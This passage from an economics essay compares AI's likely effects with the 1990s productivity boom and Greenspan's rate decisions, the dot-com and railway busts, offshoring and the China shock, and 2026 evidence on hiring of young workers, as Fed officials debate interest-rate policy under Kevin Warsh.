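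The Council wrote that steam, electricity, computers and the internet ultimately led to more jobs and higher earnings. This is a claim about the long run and does not address the decades that worried Bailey. The Council said AI could be an exception if it "develops agency", meaning it can work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity without creating new demand for labour. It repeated the comparison and the possible exception in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report.

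Steam offers no evidence about that exception, because steam engines could not take over the work of deciding what to do. The Council's own paper offers some, since it judged in January that AI agents could not yet carry out substantial projects by themselves but also reported that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. At that rate, task length would have roughly tripled by December 2026. The Council nevertheless limited its analysis to "narrow" AI, which it took to include today's agents, and left AI that could do everything people do for further study.

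## The 1990s boom, the dot-com crash and the railways

American officials draw two opposite forecasts from the 1990s. In the first, computers and the internet made workers more productive, so the economy grew quickly without much inflation, and AI will do the same. In the second, investors paid too much for internet companies and telephone networks, share prices collapsed in 2000, and AI investors could lose money the same way. The first forecast depends on an argument about interest rates that Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, won in September 1996.

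### What Greenspan saw in 1996

By mid-1996 US unemployment was about 5.5% and starting to fall. Fed staff thought inflation would pick up once unemployment dropped below a level they estimated at 5.5% to 6%, so a "substantial minority" of the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates. Official productivity figures seemed to support them. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that, on the first estimates, growth in output per hour slowed from 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later.

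Greenspan thought the productivity figures were too low, because hourly pay and profit margins were rising across the economy while prices were not rising any faster. Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour, its workers make 10 units an hour, and each unit sells for $3. Labour costs $2 a unit and, ignoring other costs, the firm keeps $1. If pay rises to $21 and the margin to $1.05 while the price stays at $3, labour must cost only $1.95 a unit, so workers must make almost 8% more per hour. Greenspan told the committee that the only explanation was that productivity was "rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate", according to the transcript quoted in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman, 2026).

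Greenspan also noticed that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up in 1993, when the economy was still sluggish, which suggested that plant managers expected good returns. He had staff go through decades of productivity data. As Wiseman recounts, the official numbers implied that service businesses, from shops to law firms, had been getting less productive for years while spending heavily on technology, which Greenspan didn't believe. He also thought that fear of losing their jobs to automation was discouraging workers from demanding large pay rises.

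The committee left its interest rate at 5.25%. Underlying inflation kept falling through 1997, and unemployment fell to 4.7% that December. The original productivity figures had shown growth slowing from 3.4% to 0.4%, but statisticians later revised them to show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Greenspan's success is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because Fed officials had reasoned in much the same way in the 1980s and been wrong. Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, trace this reasoning in the committee's transcripts. In 1984 the president of the Boston Fed noted that the boom in business equipment was substantially "all electronics", which seemed to promise faster productivity growth, and cited firms that expected extraordinary gains. Paul Volcker, then the chairman, agreed. Staff kept their forecast at about 1.25% a year, close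 to the decade's eventual average of 1.4%, but they then missed the acceleration that began in 1995. Officials who cite only 1996 therefore leave out the 1980s, when firms' reports about a new technology were misleading.

This matters for AI because some forecasters now treat weak statistics as a hopeful sign. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that if today mirrors the mid-1990s, the country may be in the early stages of a boom "that will only become clear in retrospect". They may well be right, but as with the J-curve, weak figures alone can't show whether a boom is coming.

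### Why faster productivity growth can move interest rates either way

Warsh and Bessent concluded from 1996 that a central bank should accommodate a technology boom. Bessent said in January 2026 that President Trump wanted a Fed chairman with "an open, Greenspan-like mind". Warsh had called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" in a December 2025 interview, according to GlobeSt, a property news site.

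They argue for lower rates on the grounds that higher productivity expands supply. When workers produce more per hour, each unit costs less to make, so firms raise prices more slowly. Potential output also rises, so the economy can grow faster without causing inflation. A central bank that misses this change will mistake healthy growth for overheating and set rates too high, an error Greenspan avoided.

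Demand pushes the other way, as Barr argued, because households and firms that expect higher incomes borrow to spend now. The economy can't yet produce the extra goods, so prices rise unless something restrains the spending. Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, explained this to the committee in May 1997 and concluded that the Fed would have to raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) even if Greenspan was right about productivity. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, two economists who worked with Broaddus's bank, had estimated that real rates would have to rise by at least one percentage point for every extra point of productivity growth.

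The size of each effect depends largely on whether people see the gains coming. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) tests this in a model economy, following an argument that Goolsbee made in May. The central bank in the model follows a version of the Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates:

> policy rate = natural rate of interest + response to inflation above or below target + response to output above or below potential

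The economists ran two simulations in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster for ten years. In the first, the gains surprise people every year. Nobody spends in advance, so the natural rate doesn't change. Inflation falls, and the central bank sets its rate about 0.75 points lower. In the second, everyone expects the gains from the start. Inflation falls by about as much, but the natural rate rises because people want to spend early, and the central bank sets its rate about 0.5 points higher. Inflation and output are nearly the same in both simulations, so the 1.25-point difference in the central bank's rate is roughly the rise in the natural rate, a little more than Goodfriend and King's minimum.

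In a third run, people expect the gains, but the central bank ignores the change in the natural rate and reacts only to observed inflation. Inflation then rises at first instead of falling, and the bank ends up raising rates further than if it had acted early.

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, objected that people don't bring forward that much spending. Many keep their spending steady out of habit, and others have no savings and can't borrow. The Chicago Fed economists added both features, with about a third of households living hand to mouth, and the direction of the results did not change. The model is still very simple. Its basic version has no investment, and everyone in it expects to share in the gains.

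That last assumption may not hold for AI. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) noted that AI could displace workers, cut labour's share of income and increase inequality, which would push the natural rate down. People who expect to lose their jobs have reason to save instead of borrowing. So one good argument for lower rates relies on AI replacing workers on a scale that the internet did not, and an official who makes it can't also use the 1990s to reassure people about jobs.

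Like Lane, Musalem thought that a lasting rise in productivity growth could push interest rates up, whereas a short burst would mainly lower costs and so justify lower rates. By this reasoning, if AI is the greatest productivity wave of anyone's lifetime, and people know it, rates should probably go up.

Warsh's defenders also argue for low rates on the grounds that tight money would discourage the investment that expands supply. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* warns of less equipment, fewer new facilities and weaker productivity growth if the Fed underestimates the country's capacity. Musalem answered that this requires faith both that the technology will deliver and that interest rates have much effect on investment in it. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, said in October 2025 that AI investment was not "particularly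 interest rate sensitive", according to a summary of Fed remarks by the investment firm Yardeni Research (2026). If so, low rates would mainly increase spending outside AI.

### Whether 2026 resembles 1996 or 1999

Greenspan's Fed did not cut rates to make room for the boom. It cut its rate early in 1996 because forecasters expected economic growth to slow sharply. It raised the rate by a quarter point in March 1997, and with inflation falling, the real rate reached about 3%. It did not cut again until 1998, after financial crises in Asia and Russia and the near collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Between June 1999 and May 2000, it raised the rate six times, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, complained that Warsh and Bessent remember the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996 but overlook the Greenspan of 1999 and 2000.

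Broaddus's record is mixed as well. He predicted higher inflation in 1997, voted against the majority twice that year because he wanted tighter policy, and admitted in May 1998 that the inflation had not come. A year later Greenspan told the committee that members leaning towards higher rates had "the arguments strongly on your side". Greenspan was right when few people believed in the boom, but the case for Broaddus's position became stronger as that belief spread.

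The figures for the two earlier periods come from the St. Louis Fed, the Chicago Fed and Wiseman. Most of the 2026 figures come from Warsh's Jackson Hole speech in August.

| | 1996 | 1999–2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's interest rate | Cut to 5.25% early in the year, then held | Raised from 4.75% to 6.5% | About 3.6% early in the year |
| Unemployment | About 5.5% in mid-year, then falling | 3.8% by April 2000 | 4.1% in August |
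| Inflation | About 3% | Below 2% for much of 1997–99, then rising | 3.7% in August |
| First official productivity figures | Slowing | Fast growth | Fast growth on average since 2023 |
| Do people expect the gains? | Few do | Widely | Widely |

The year 2026 looks like 1999 on the last row, which matters most in the Chicago Fed's model. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) argues that business leaders take an AI boom for granted even more than they did the 1990s technology boom, and that investment and share prices already reflect it. Goolsbee concluded in a speech, reported in Dawn's *'Rising productivity could fuel inflation'* (2026), that "the bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise to prevent overheating."

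Other conditions were also more favourable for Greenspan. In the 1990s countries were lowering tariffs, immigration to the United States was high, the government was moving into surplus, and a recession in Asia made commodities cheap. In 2026 tariffs are up, immigration is down and the deficit is large. Computers also got cheaper as firms bought more of them, whereas building data centres has raised the prices of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Rugaber reported that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record.

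Officials disagree about whether a productivity boom has started. The Chicago Fed economists calculate that output per hour has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% between 2011 and 2019. Musalem used a longer comparison and found that productivity growth had only recovered to near its average since the Second World War. He credited much of the recovery to automation that firms bought when labour became expensive after the pandemic. If so, the recovery is a poor guide to what AI will do. St. Louis Fed staff put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at 25% in the first quarter of 2026.

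Most academic economists polled outside the Fed expected AI to have little effect on inflation. In the February 2026 poll of 45 academics, by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago, 58% thought the AI boom would change inflation by 0.2 percentage points or less. Among all respondents, 28% expected a larger increase and 13% a larger decrease. *The Daily Dish*, published by the think tank American Action Forum, adds that the question covered only the next two years and that respondents gave much the same answer about the neutral, or natural, interest rate. The poll is therefore good evidence against cutting rates soon because of AI, but it doesn't test Warsh's belief about the longer run.

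Musalem cited the 1970s, a precedent that officials mention much less often. Fed policymakers in that decade overestimated productivity growth and the economy's potential, kept policy too loose, and let inflation take hold. Volcker's Fed needed very high interest rates and a severe recession to end it. Greenspan avoided the opposite mistake, which is to trust a boom too late. Which mistake seems more dangerous to an official depends largely on which decade they compare with the present.

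### Warsh as nominee and as chairman

Trump nominated Warsh on 30 January 2026. This was partly a surprise, because as a Fed governor after the 2007–09 recession Warsh had wrongly warned that inflation would soon speed up. Warsh (2026) told the Senate in April that America's growth potential "is rising" and called the moment perhaps the most significant "hinge point in a couple of generations".

After taking office in late May, Warsh stayed optimistic about AI but stopped drawing conclusions about interest rates from it. At a press conference in June, a reporter asked whether AI investment was more likely to raise demand or productivity. "There's a race between supply and demand," Warsh said, and he passed the question to a task force, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. His answer fairly describes his disagreement with Goolsbee and Barr, but as nominee he had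 seemed sure which side would win. In July he told Congress that there would be more jobs and higher pay "if this follows prior trends", then added that this technology shock "is likely more significant", as FedScoop reported. The second remark weakens the first, since a larger shock might not follow prior trends.

At Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference in Wyoming, Warsh mostly asked questions about AI and did not answer them. He asked whether it would work alongside labour or compete with it, whether the next generation of models would need even more capital or help to design something cheaper, and how much of the gain would go to AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers rather than to other businesses and consumers. He was much firmer about inflation, saying that the Fed's main focus should be on prices. More than half of the goods and services in the Fed's preferred price index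 had risen in price by at least 3% over the past year, compared with about a third in the two decades before the pandemic. Warsh had become chairman arguing that AI could justify interest-rate cuts, but his speech opened the way to a rise.

At the same conference, Kenneth Rogoff, a former IMF chief economist, said that interest rates would probably go up if AI did sharply raise growth (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh raises stakes for Fed's next meeting*).

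Some observers doubt that Warsh has changed his mind. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the economist Harris notes that Warsh closed a press conference by saying "strong productivity-led growth is not something that we fear". Harris reads this as keeping the logic for rate cuts without making the case for them. In the newspaper column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) argues that the case for cuts is a bet on the long run, while AI is clearly adding to inflation now.

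By October, Warsh was calling AI a "shock" that would eventually create wealth, though the path could be "very bumpy". ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported the remarks, which he made at the IMF's annual meetings. At the Fed's San Francisco conference in November, he spent more time on the dangers than in earlier speeches but didn't mention inflation. Many of his colleagues blamed data centres for part of that inflation and were signalling support for further rate rises. A few days earlier, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell. Ten months after the nomination, the Fed's public argument had moved much closer to Broaddus's position than to Greenspan's in 1996.

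### Railways, fibre-optic cable and internet shares

In November, Warsh warned of a slowdown that would follow a fall in share prices and bring "a more notable rise in unemployment". The same sequence occurred after 2000. The Nasdaq index, which includes most large American technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

But productivity did not fall with the shares. *The Greenspan legacy*, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published when Greenspan died in 2026, reports that US productivity growth stayed at 2.5 to 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, so the crash came in the middle of the productivity boom. Officials who present a productivity boom and an investment bust as alternatives, as Barr does in his scenarios, may therefore be separating two things that can happen together. A crash in AI shares would be a serious problem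 for the Fed, but it would be poor evidence that AI doesn't work.

Railways show how investors can lose money on a technology that benefits other people. When several companies build lines between the same towns, they compete for passengers and fares fall, which benefits travellers at shareholders' expense. Similarly, in the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their traffic required. Many went bankrupt, and other firms later used the cheap capacity to carry growing internet traffic.

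An AI bust would probably leave less behind than the railway and dot-com busts did. Railway lines and buried cables last for decades, but the chips that make up much of the cost of a data centre lose most of their value within several years as better ones appear. If a crash left data centres idle for five years, the buildings and power connections would survive, but the computers would be out of date. The comforting version of the railway comparison, in which the bubble at least pays for the infrastructure, therefore fits AI worse than it fits the internet.

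Powell argued in October 2025 that AI was not another dot-com bubble, because today's companies "actually have earnings". That distinguishes them from the many internet firms that never made a profit, but not from those firms' suppliers. Cisco, which sold networking equipment, was very profitable in 2000, but its shares lost more than 80% of their value once customers stopped building. Chipmakers' profits today also depend on other companies continuing to invest, so earnings can't show whether that investment will pay off.

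Officials also look at borrowing, but the same measure can be read in opposite ways. Credit spreads are the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, and they narrow when lenders see little risk. At Jackson Hole, Warsh reported that spreads were near the bottom of their historical range and that banks were lending on fairly easy terms, which he took mainly as a sign that Fed policy was not holding back the economy. The Atlantic Council lists narrow spreads as a warning sign, along with overvalued technology shares, rising hedge fund borrowing and the growth of private credit, in which funds rather than banks lend to companies and disclose little. Spreads are usually narrow before a crash, so they are a poor guide to whether one is coming.

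How the data centres were financed matters more than how far shares fall. If shareholders paid, a crash makes them poorer and they spend less, but if lenders paid, it can leave banks and funds with losses that stop them lending to anyone else. The Atlantic Council's main criticism of Greenspan concerns the risk to lenders. He judged productivity correctly but opposed regulating new financial products, including the credit default swaps that were central to the 2008 crisis. In October 2008 he admitted that his approach had been flawed.

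A bust would also reduce growth directly. Warsh said that more than half of the growth in business investment in 2026 probably came from AI. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, so growth can slow even if AI spending doesn't fall. If AI investment rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year. This is why Warsh said he was watching how fast growth in investment and profits was speeding up or slowing down.

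The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, relays an estimate that AI companies' share prices imply productivity growth about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for the next five to ten years. On the same measure, the ECB's fast path adds no more than about 0.6 points, and the top of the OECD's range is 1.3. If official forecasters are right about productivity, AI companies are probably overvalued, and the forecasters' central case should include a fall in share prices. The estimate comes from a single unnamed investor, and AI companies could also make high profits by taking business from other firms, without raising productivity much. Even so, a central bank that forecasts modest productivity gains and treats a crash as an unlikely side scenario needs to explain how both can be right.

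Officials who compare AI to the 1990s focus on inflation, share prices and debt, whether they remember the boom or the bust. Central banks know how to measure these and have tools to deal with them. Bad investments and bad loans hurt people in the dot-com crash, while the servers and cables kept working as their owners intended. A forecaster who works from that decade will count the money at risk in AI companies, but will find no precedent there for losses caused by an AI system that its owners could not control.

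## Offshoring and the China shock: AI as competing labour

At the Fed's San Francisco conference in November 2026, economists warned Warsh that white-collar workers might go through a "China shock", Central Banking reported. The phrase refers to the surge in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which put many American factory workers out of work. This comparison differs from those with electricity or the internet because the factory workers lost their jobs to other workers, not to a machine.

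AI threatens office workers in the same way as offshoring. Suppose an insurer pays its own clerk $30 to process a claim, and a contractor in Manila offers to do it for $10. The insurer can have the same work done without the clerk, and it would face the same choice if an AI service charged $10. An electric motor, by contrast, usually still needed somebody to run the machine it drove, and that person then produced more. Forecasters who compare AI with a machine therefore mostly ask how much more each worker will produce, while those who compare it with offshoring ask how many people will lose their work and what those people will do next.

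In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, recalls telling a reporter that, if he had to pick between 20 staff members and today's AI systems, he "would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman then went further and estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He was treating AI, from an employer's point of view, as labour that competes with human staff, though whether forecasters should model it as labour is a separate dispute.

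A 12% cost saving has the same effect in the task formula whether it comes from a contractor or from software. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's *Trading Tasks* (2008) showed that cheaper offshoring affects a firm much as a technology that makes its workers more productive would. In their model, cheaper offshoring can even raise the pay of the group whose tasks move abroad, because firms that save money expand. Comparing AI to offshoring therefore changes a forecaster's assumptions about jobs, wages and prices, but not the TFP estimate.

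### Blinder's forecast for office work

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, argued in *Offshoring: The Next Industrial Revolution?* (2006) that cheap communications had changed which Americans had to compete with foreigners. Their exposure now depended on whether they could deliver their work electronically without much loss of quality, as a programmer can and a nurse can't, rather than on their education. Blinder guessed that 28 to 42 million service jobs were open to foreign competition, two to three times the number of manufacturing jobs.

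A year later Blinder assessed more than 800 occupations and estimated that firms could potentially move 22% to 29% of American jobs abroad within a decade or two. Programmers were at the top of the list. He expected a long and painful transition, but did not predict that all these jobs would go or that mass unemployment would follow.

The economist Adam Ozimek later checked the list, and Casselman reported the results in the *New York Times* article *The White-Collar Job Apocalypse That Didn't Happen* (2019). Of the 26 most offshorable occupations with usable data, 15 had gained jobs over the previous decade and 11 had lost them. Together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while the next tier had gained more than 1.5 million. Many firms had evidently let Americans do these jobs from home instead of moving them abroad. The number of programmers roughly halved, but the number of software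 developers grew by more than the number of programming jobs lost.

Blinder measured what forecasters now call exposure and found that a quarter of American jobs were exposed to offshoring. More than ten years later, hardly any of the feared losses had occurred. That is a good reason to be cautious about the IMF's estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI.

But a firm using AI avoids most of the obstacles to offshoring. To offshore work, it had to find a supplier, negotiate a contract, move enough work to justify the trouble and manage people in another time zone. With AI, a clerk can hand over a single letter at midnight. The firm still has to explain what it wants and check what comes back, as it did with the contractor, and I would guess this is now most of the cost.

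### How economists measured the China shock

Economists in the 1990s mostly expected workers who lost their jobs to imports to find others, in a different industry or a different town. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by dividing the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and comparing those that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less:

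> a zone's exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US workers × growth in imports from China) ÷ all workers in the zone

If furniture imports from China rise by $1 billion, a zone with 1% of the country's furniture workers is assigned $10 million of that increase. If the zone has 5,000 workers, its exposure is $2,000 per worker.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would help local factories too. To exclude this effect, the three economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict import growth in each industry. They found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points, so the furniture zone would lose 1.2 points. Wages outside manufacturing also fell, and more people claimed disability and other benefits.

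With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated that the competition cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, attributes 59.3% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to this competition. Manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in that time, so this is also roughly 2.4 million.

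In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that the import surge levelled off around 2010, but the exposed places still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per person in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with two co-authors, followed individual workers. The number of jobs in exposed places recovered after 2010, but young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled nearly all the new ones, largely in lower-paid services. Few former factory workers took these jobs, and few moved away.

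Comparing places measures only how much worse the exposed places did than others, so it overstates the national loss if cheap imports helped the unexposed places. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) instead used a model of the whole economy and estimated a loss of about 0.55 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, with Americans slightly better off on average.

Nick Bloom, who sat on the panel that Warsh moderated in San Francisco, found with three colleagues that cities with many graduates largely replaced their lost manufacturing jobs with service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South did not. If education explains the difference, the office workers most exposed to AI should adapt better than furniture workers did. But the jobs that replaced manufacturing in the educated cities were in research, management and similar office work, which AI can also do.

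### Who makes the comparison

Few officials compare AI to offshoring or the China shock. Lane, Barr, Bailey, Nagel and Alexopoulos all took their main precedents from earlier technologies. The November remark about China came from the Fed's guests. The San Francisco Fed's published agenda has sessions on the pace of adoption and on how AI will reshape the economy, but none on trade. In July Warsh had likened AI to "previous positive technology shocks", according to FedScoop.

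The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) builds the technology comparison into the task force's remit by asking it to assess "new general-purpose technologies", including AI. The task force's three leaders are Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies; a Microsoft executive; and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. They know the technology well, but none of them works mainly on what happens to people who lose their jobs.

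One of Warsh's three scenarios at the conference looks much like a China shock. In it, growth stays above its long-run average while unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment because, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), "some jobs are displaced, rather than complemented, by technology". Warsh blamed the higher unemployment on automation and friction in the labour market. He stressed that the scenarios were illustrations, not forecasts.

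The nearest thing to an official use of the factory precedent is reassuring. In April 2026, members of an advisory panel to the New York Fed (2026) noted that manufacturing's share of employment had taken 50 years and several external shocks to fall from a third to a tenth. They added that the sectors most exposed to AI, such as technology, employ a small share of the workforce. But the decline in manufacturing was fastest between 2000 and 2010, when the American industry lost about a third of its jobs, partly because of the recession. Counting only workers in the most exposed sectors also understates exposure, because insurers, hospitals and councils employ people to do exposed work such as writing reports.

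Outside government, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has made the comparison most forcefully, and he sees it as good news. In Rogelberg's account, Slok argued that the AI shock is following "the same playbook" as the China shock. Overall unemployment stayed low after 2001, cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, and the sector's real output rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024. Slok expects AI to make professional services cheaper, so that people buy more of them. He points to radiology, where AI has automated part of the work and the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade.

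Autor disagrees with Slok. He told a podcast that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". Imports forced American firms to cut prices, so firms saw only harm, whereas AI will look to many of them like higher productivity. Autor also expects AI to take over particular functions across the whole economy instead of hitting certain industries and regions. He thinks this could change the labour market more than the China shock did, though without wiping out any one profession.

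Both can be right about the part they cover. Slok's numbers are national totals, and the China studies became famous for showing how much such totals had hidden. A forecaster who uses Slok's version includes the gains from trade but omits what the China studies found.

### Typists and switchboard operators

Alexopoulos compares AI with computers, which replaced typists and switchboard operators without reducing total employment. This comparison is closer to what most officials say about jobs. In its summary of the speech, the Bank of Canada (2026) adds that computerisation affected some workers differently from others, and concedes that firms are hiring fewer people for entry-level coding and customer service.

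The history of switchboards supports part of this. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, which began replacing operators with mechanical switches in the 1920s. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young women. AT&T converted cities at different times, which made it possible to compare them. Young women who came of age after a conversion were as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working ten years later.

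In both the switchboard and furniture factory cases, later arrivals found work, while the people who already had the jobs were left worse off. Alexopoulos is right that total employment held up, but, as with the handloom weavers, the total doesn't show what happened to the people displaced.

### What changes in the forecast

If AI displaced workers on the scale of the China shock, national employment and output growth would fall only slightly. The higher estimate of China shock losses, 2.4 million jobs, was under 2% of American employment in 2000. Spread over twelve years, a similar loss would cut employment growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, so output growth would fall by about 0.1 points a year. That would still offset half the TFP gain on the ECB's slow path, which assumes no lasting loss of work.

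A central bank would also have trouble seeing the damage, because many people in the exposed zones stopped looking for work and statisticians no longer counted them as unemployed. An official who looked only at the unemployment rate would conclude the economy had recovered. Cutting interest rates would do little for a 55-year-old machinist in a town whose main employer had closed.

Jaravel and Sager (2019) estimated that trade with China gave American consumers about $400,000 in benefits for every job it displaced, mainly because domestic firms cut their profit margins to compete. AI would also lower prices, but for services rather than goods. Households spend about twice as much on services, so the effect on inflation could be larger. This adds another argument to Warsh's old case for low interest rates, but a less cheerful one, in which prices rise slowly partly because office workers have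 lost their bargaining power.

AI is unlikely to concentrate its damage in particular towns, and this matters for recovery. Factory workers hit by the China shock could in principle move, though few did. If AI takes away the first job in a career, people in every town will miss out and have nowhere better to go. The best evidence on that kind of harm comes from people who graduate in recessions. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered a weak labour market earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took ten years to close. They recovered because the recession ended, and forecasters have no reason to assume that AI's effects will end too.

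### Young workers in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP payroll records, which cover millions of American workers. Using records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of economy-wide job losses in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

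This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and pay did not fall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. This difference fits the idea of competing labour better than anything else in the data.

Like the China estimates, the 19% is a relative gap, so part of it may reflect growth among less exposed workers. According to Fortune (2026), critics including economists at Google disputed the finding when it first appeared. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* addresses several objections. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and after allowing for interest rates. However, it shrinks after allowing for education, some of the divergence began before generative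 AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's records do. The paper describes its results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect, which seems right to me. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found falling junior employment.

However, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent US graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, because unemployment among new graduates is highest in summer and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use to affect it. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate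 did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

Both results can be true. Suppose a fifth of young workers would normally be in highly exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall there is about 4% of all young workers, and if none of them had found other work, the unemployment rate for young workers would be about four percentage points higher. Fairlie and Wu would probably have detected a rise that large. Most of these young people must be in other jobs, perhaps ones that make less use of what they learned, or have gone back to studying.

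Ordinary offshoring is a rival explanation, since firms can send abroad much of the work they can give to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested something close to this in an earlier version of their paper, which put the relative decline at 16%. The decline held up when they excluded occupations that people can do remotely, where offshoring should show most. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work. I lean towards AI as the larger cause because of the split between tasks it does for people and tasks it helps them with, but my confidence is not much stronger than that.

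The China shock cost older workers their livelihoods, and local economies recovered as young people entered other industries. So far AI has had the opposite pattern by age, sparing experienced workers and making it harder for new ones to get hired. If that continues, forecasters can't count on new entrants to produce a recovery, and some years later firms will be short of experienced staff because they trained too few beginners.

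### Where AI differs from foreign workers

China had a large but limited supply of factory workers. As firms competed for them, wages rose, which is one reason the surge in Chinese exports levelled off. Chips and electricity limit how much work AI can do at any one time, and both are scarce in 2026. But companies can build data centres faster than a country can raise and train a workforce, and better models tend to make each task cheaper, whereas busy foreign suppliers would have raised their prices. A forecast that copies the China shock therefore includes a levelling-off after about ten years that may not happen with AI.

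Foreign workers also spend what they earn, some of it on American goods. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) found that growth in American exports worldwide largely offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. An AI system earns no wages, so the insurer's $10 goes to an AI company and on to its staff, shareholders, chipmakers and electricity suppliers. If they spend less of it than the clerk would have, demand weakens, which is the problem Rungcharoenkitkul described for very large-scale automation.

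American payments to AI companies mostly stay in the country, which makes AI less like offshoring for the United States. Canada and the euro area buy much of their AI from American companies, so a bank in Toronto that replaces a clerk with a chatbot may be importing a service. The Bank of Canada and the ECB are therefore the central banks with the most reason to compare AI to trade, but their officials prefer to compare it to electricity and computers.

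Governments could stop Chinese goods at the border, although *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected. Border controls may not work for AI, because a firm can run a freely available model on its own computers. A government that wanted to limit this would have to tax or regulate what firms do in their own offices. An employer who regrets offshoring can let the contract lapse and hire again, and until then the contractor's managers are responsible for the work. Cancelling an AI subscription is even easier, provided there are still people who know how to do the job.

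## Tool, factor of production or agent

If AI resembles electricity, people will do their own work better. If it resembles offshoring, something else will do the work for them. Economists can express the difference with a production function, an equation relating what an economy makes to what goes into making it. A simple common version is

> output = TFP × capital^⅓ × labour^⅔

The exponents are roughly the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. In yearly growth rates, this becomes

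> output growth = TFP growth + ⅓ × capital growth + ⅔ × labour growth

An economy in which TFP grows by 1%, capital by 2% and labour by 0.5% therefore grows by 2%.

The equation has no term for AI, so a forecaster has to decide where to put it. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, argued that whether AI is a transformative investment or a speculative bubble depends on "where AI enters the production function". A forecaster who puts AI in TFP assumes that people still do the work and AI makes them better at it, while one who counts AI as labour assumes that it can do a job without a person directing each step.

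### Four places for AI

The illustrations below compare output with what it would have been without AI. They leave out any extra investment that AI encourages.

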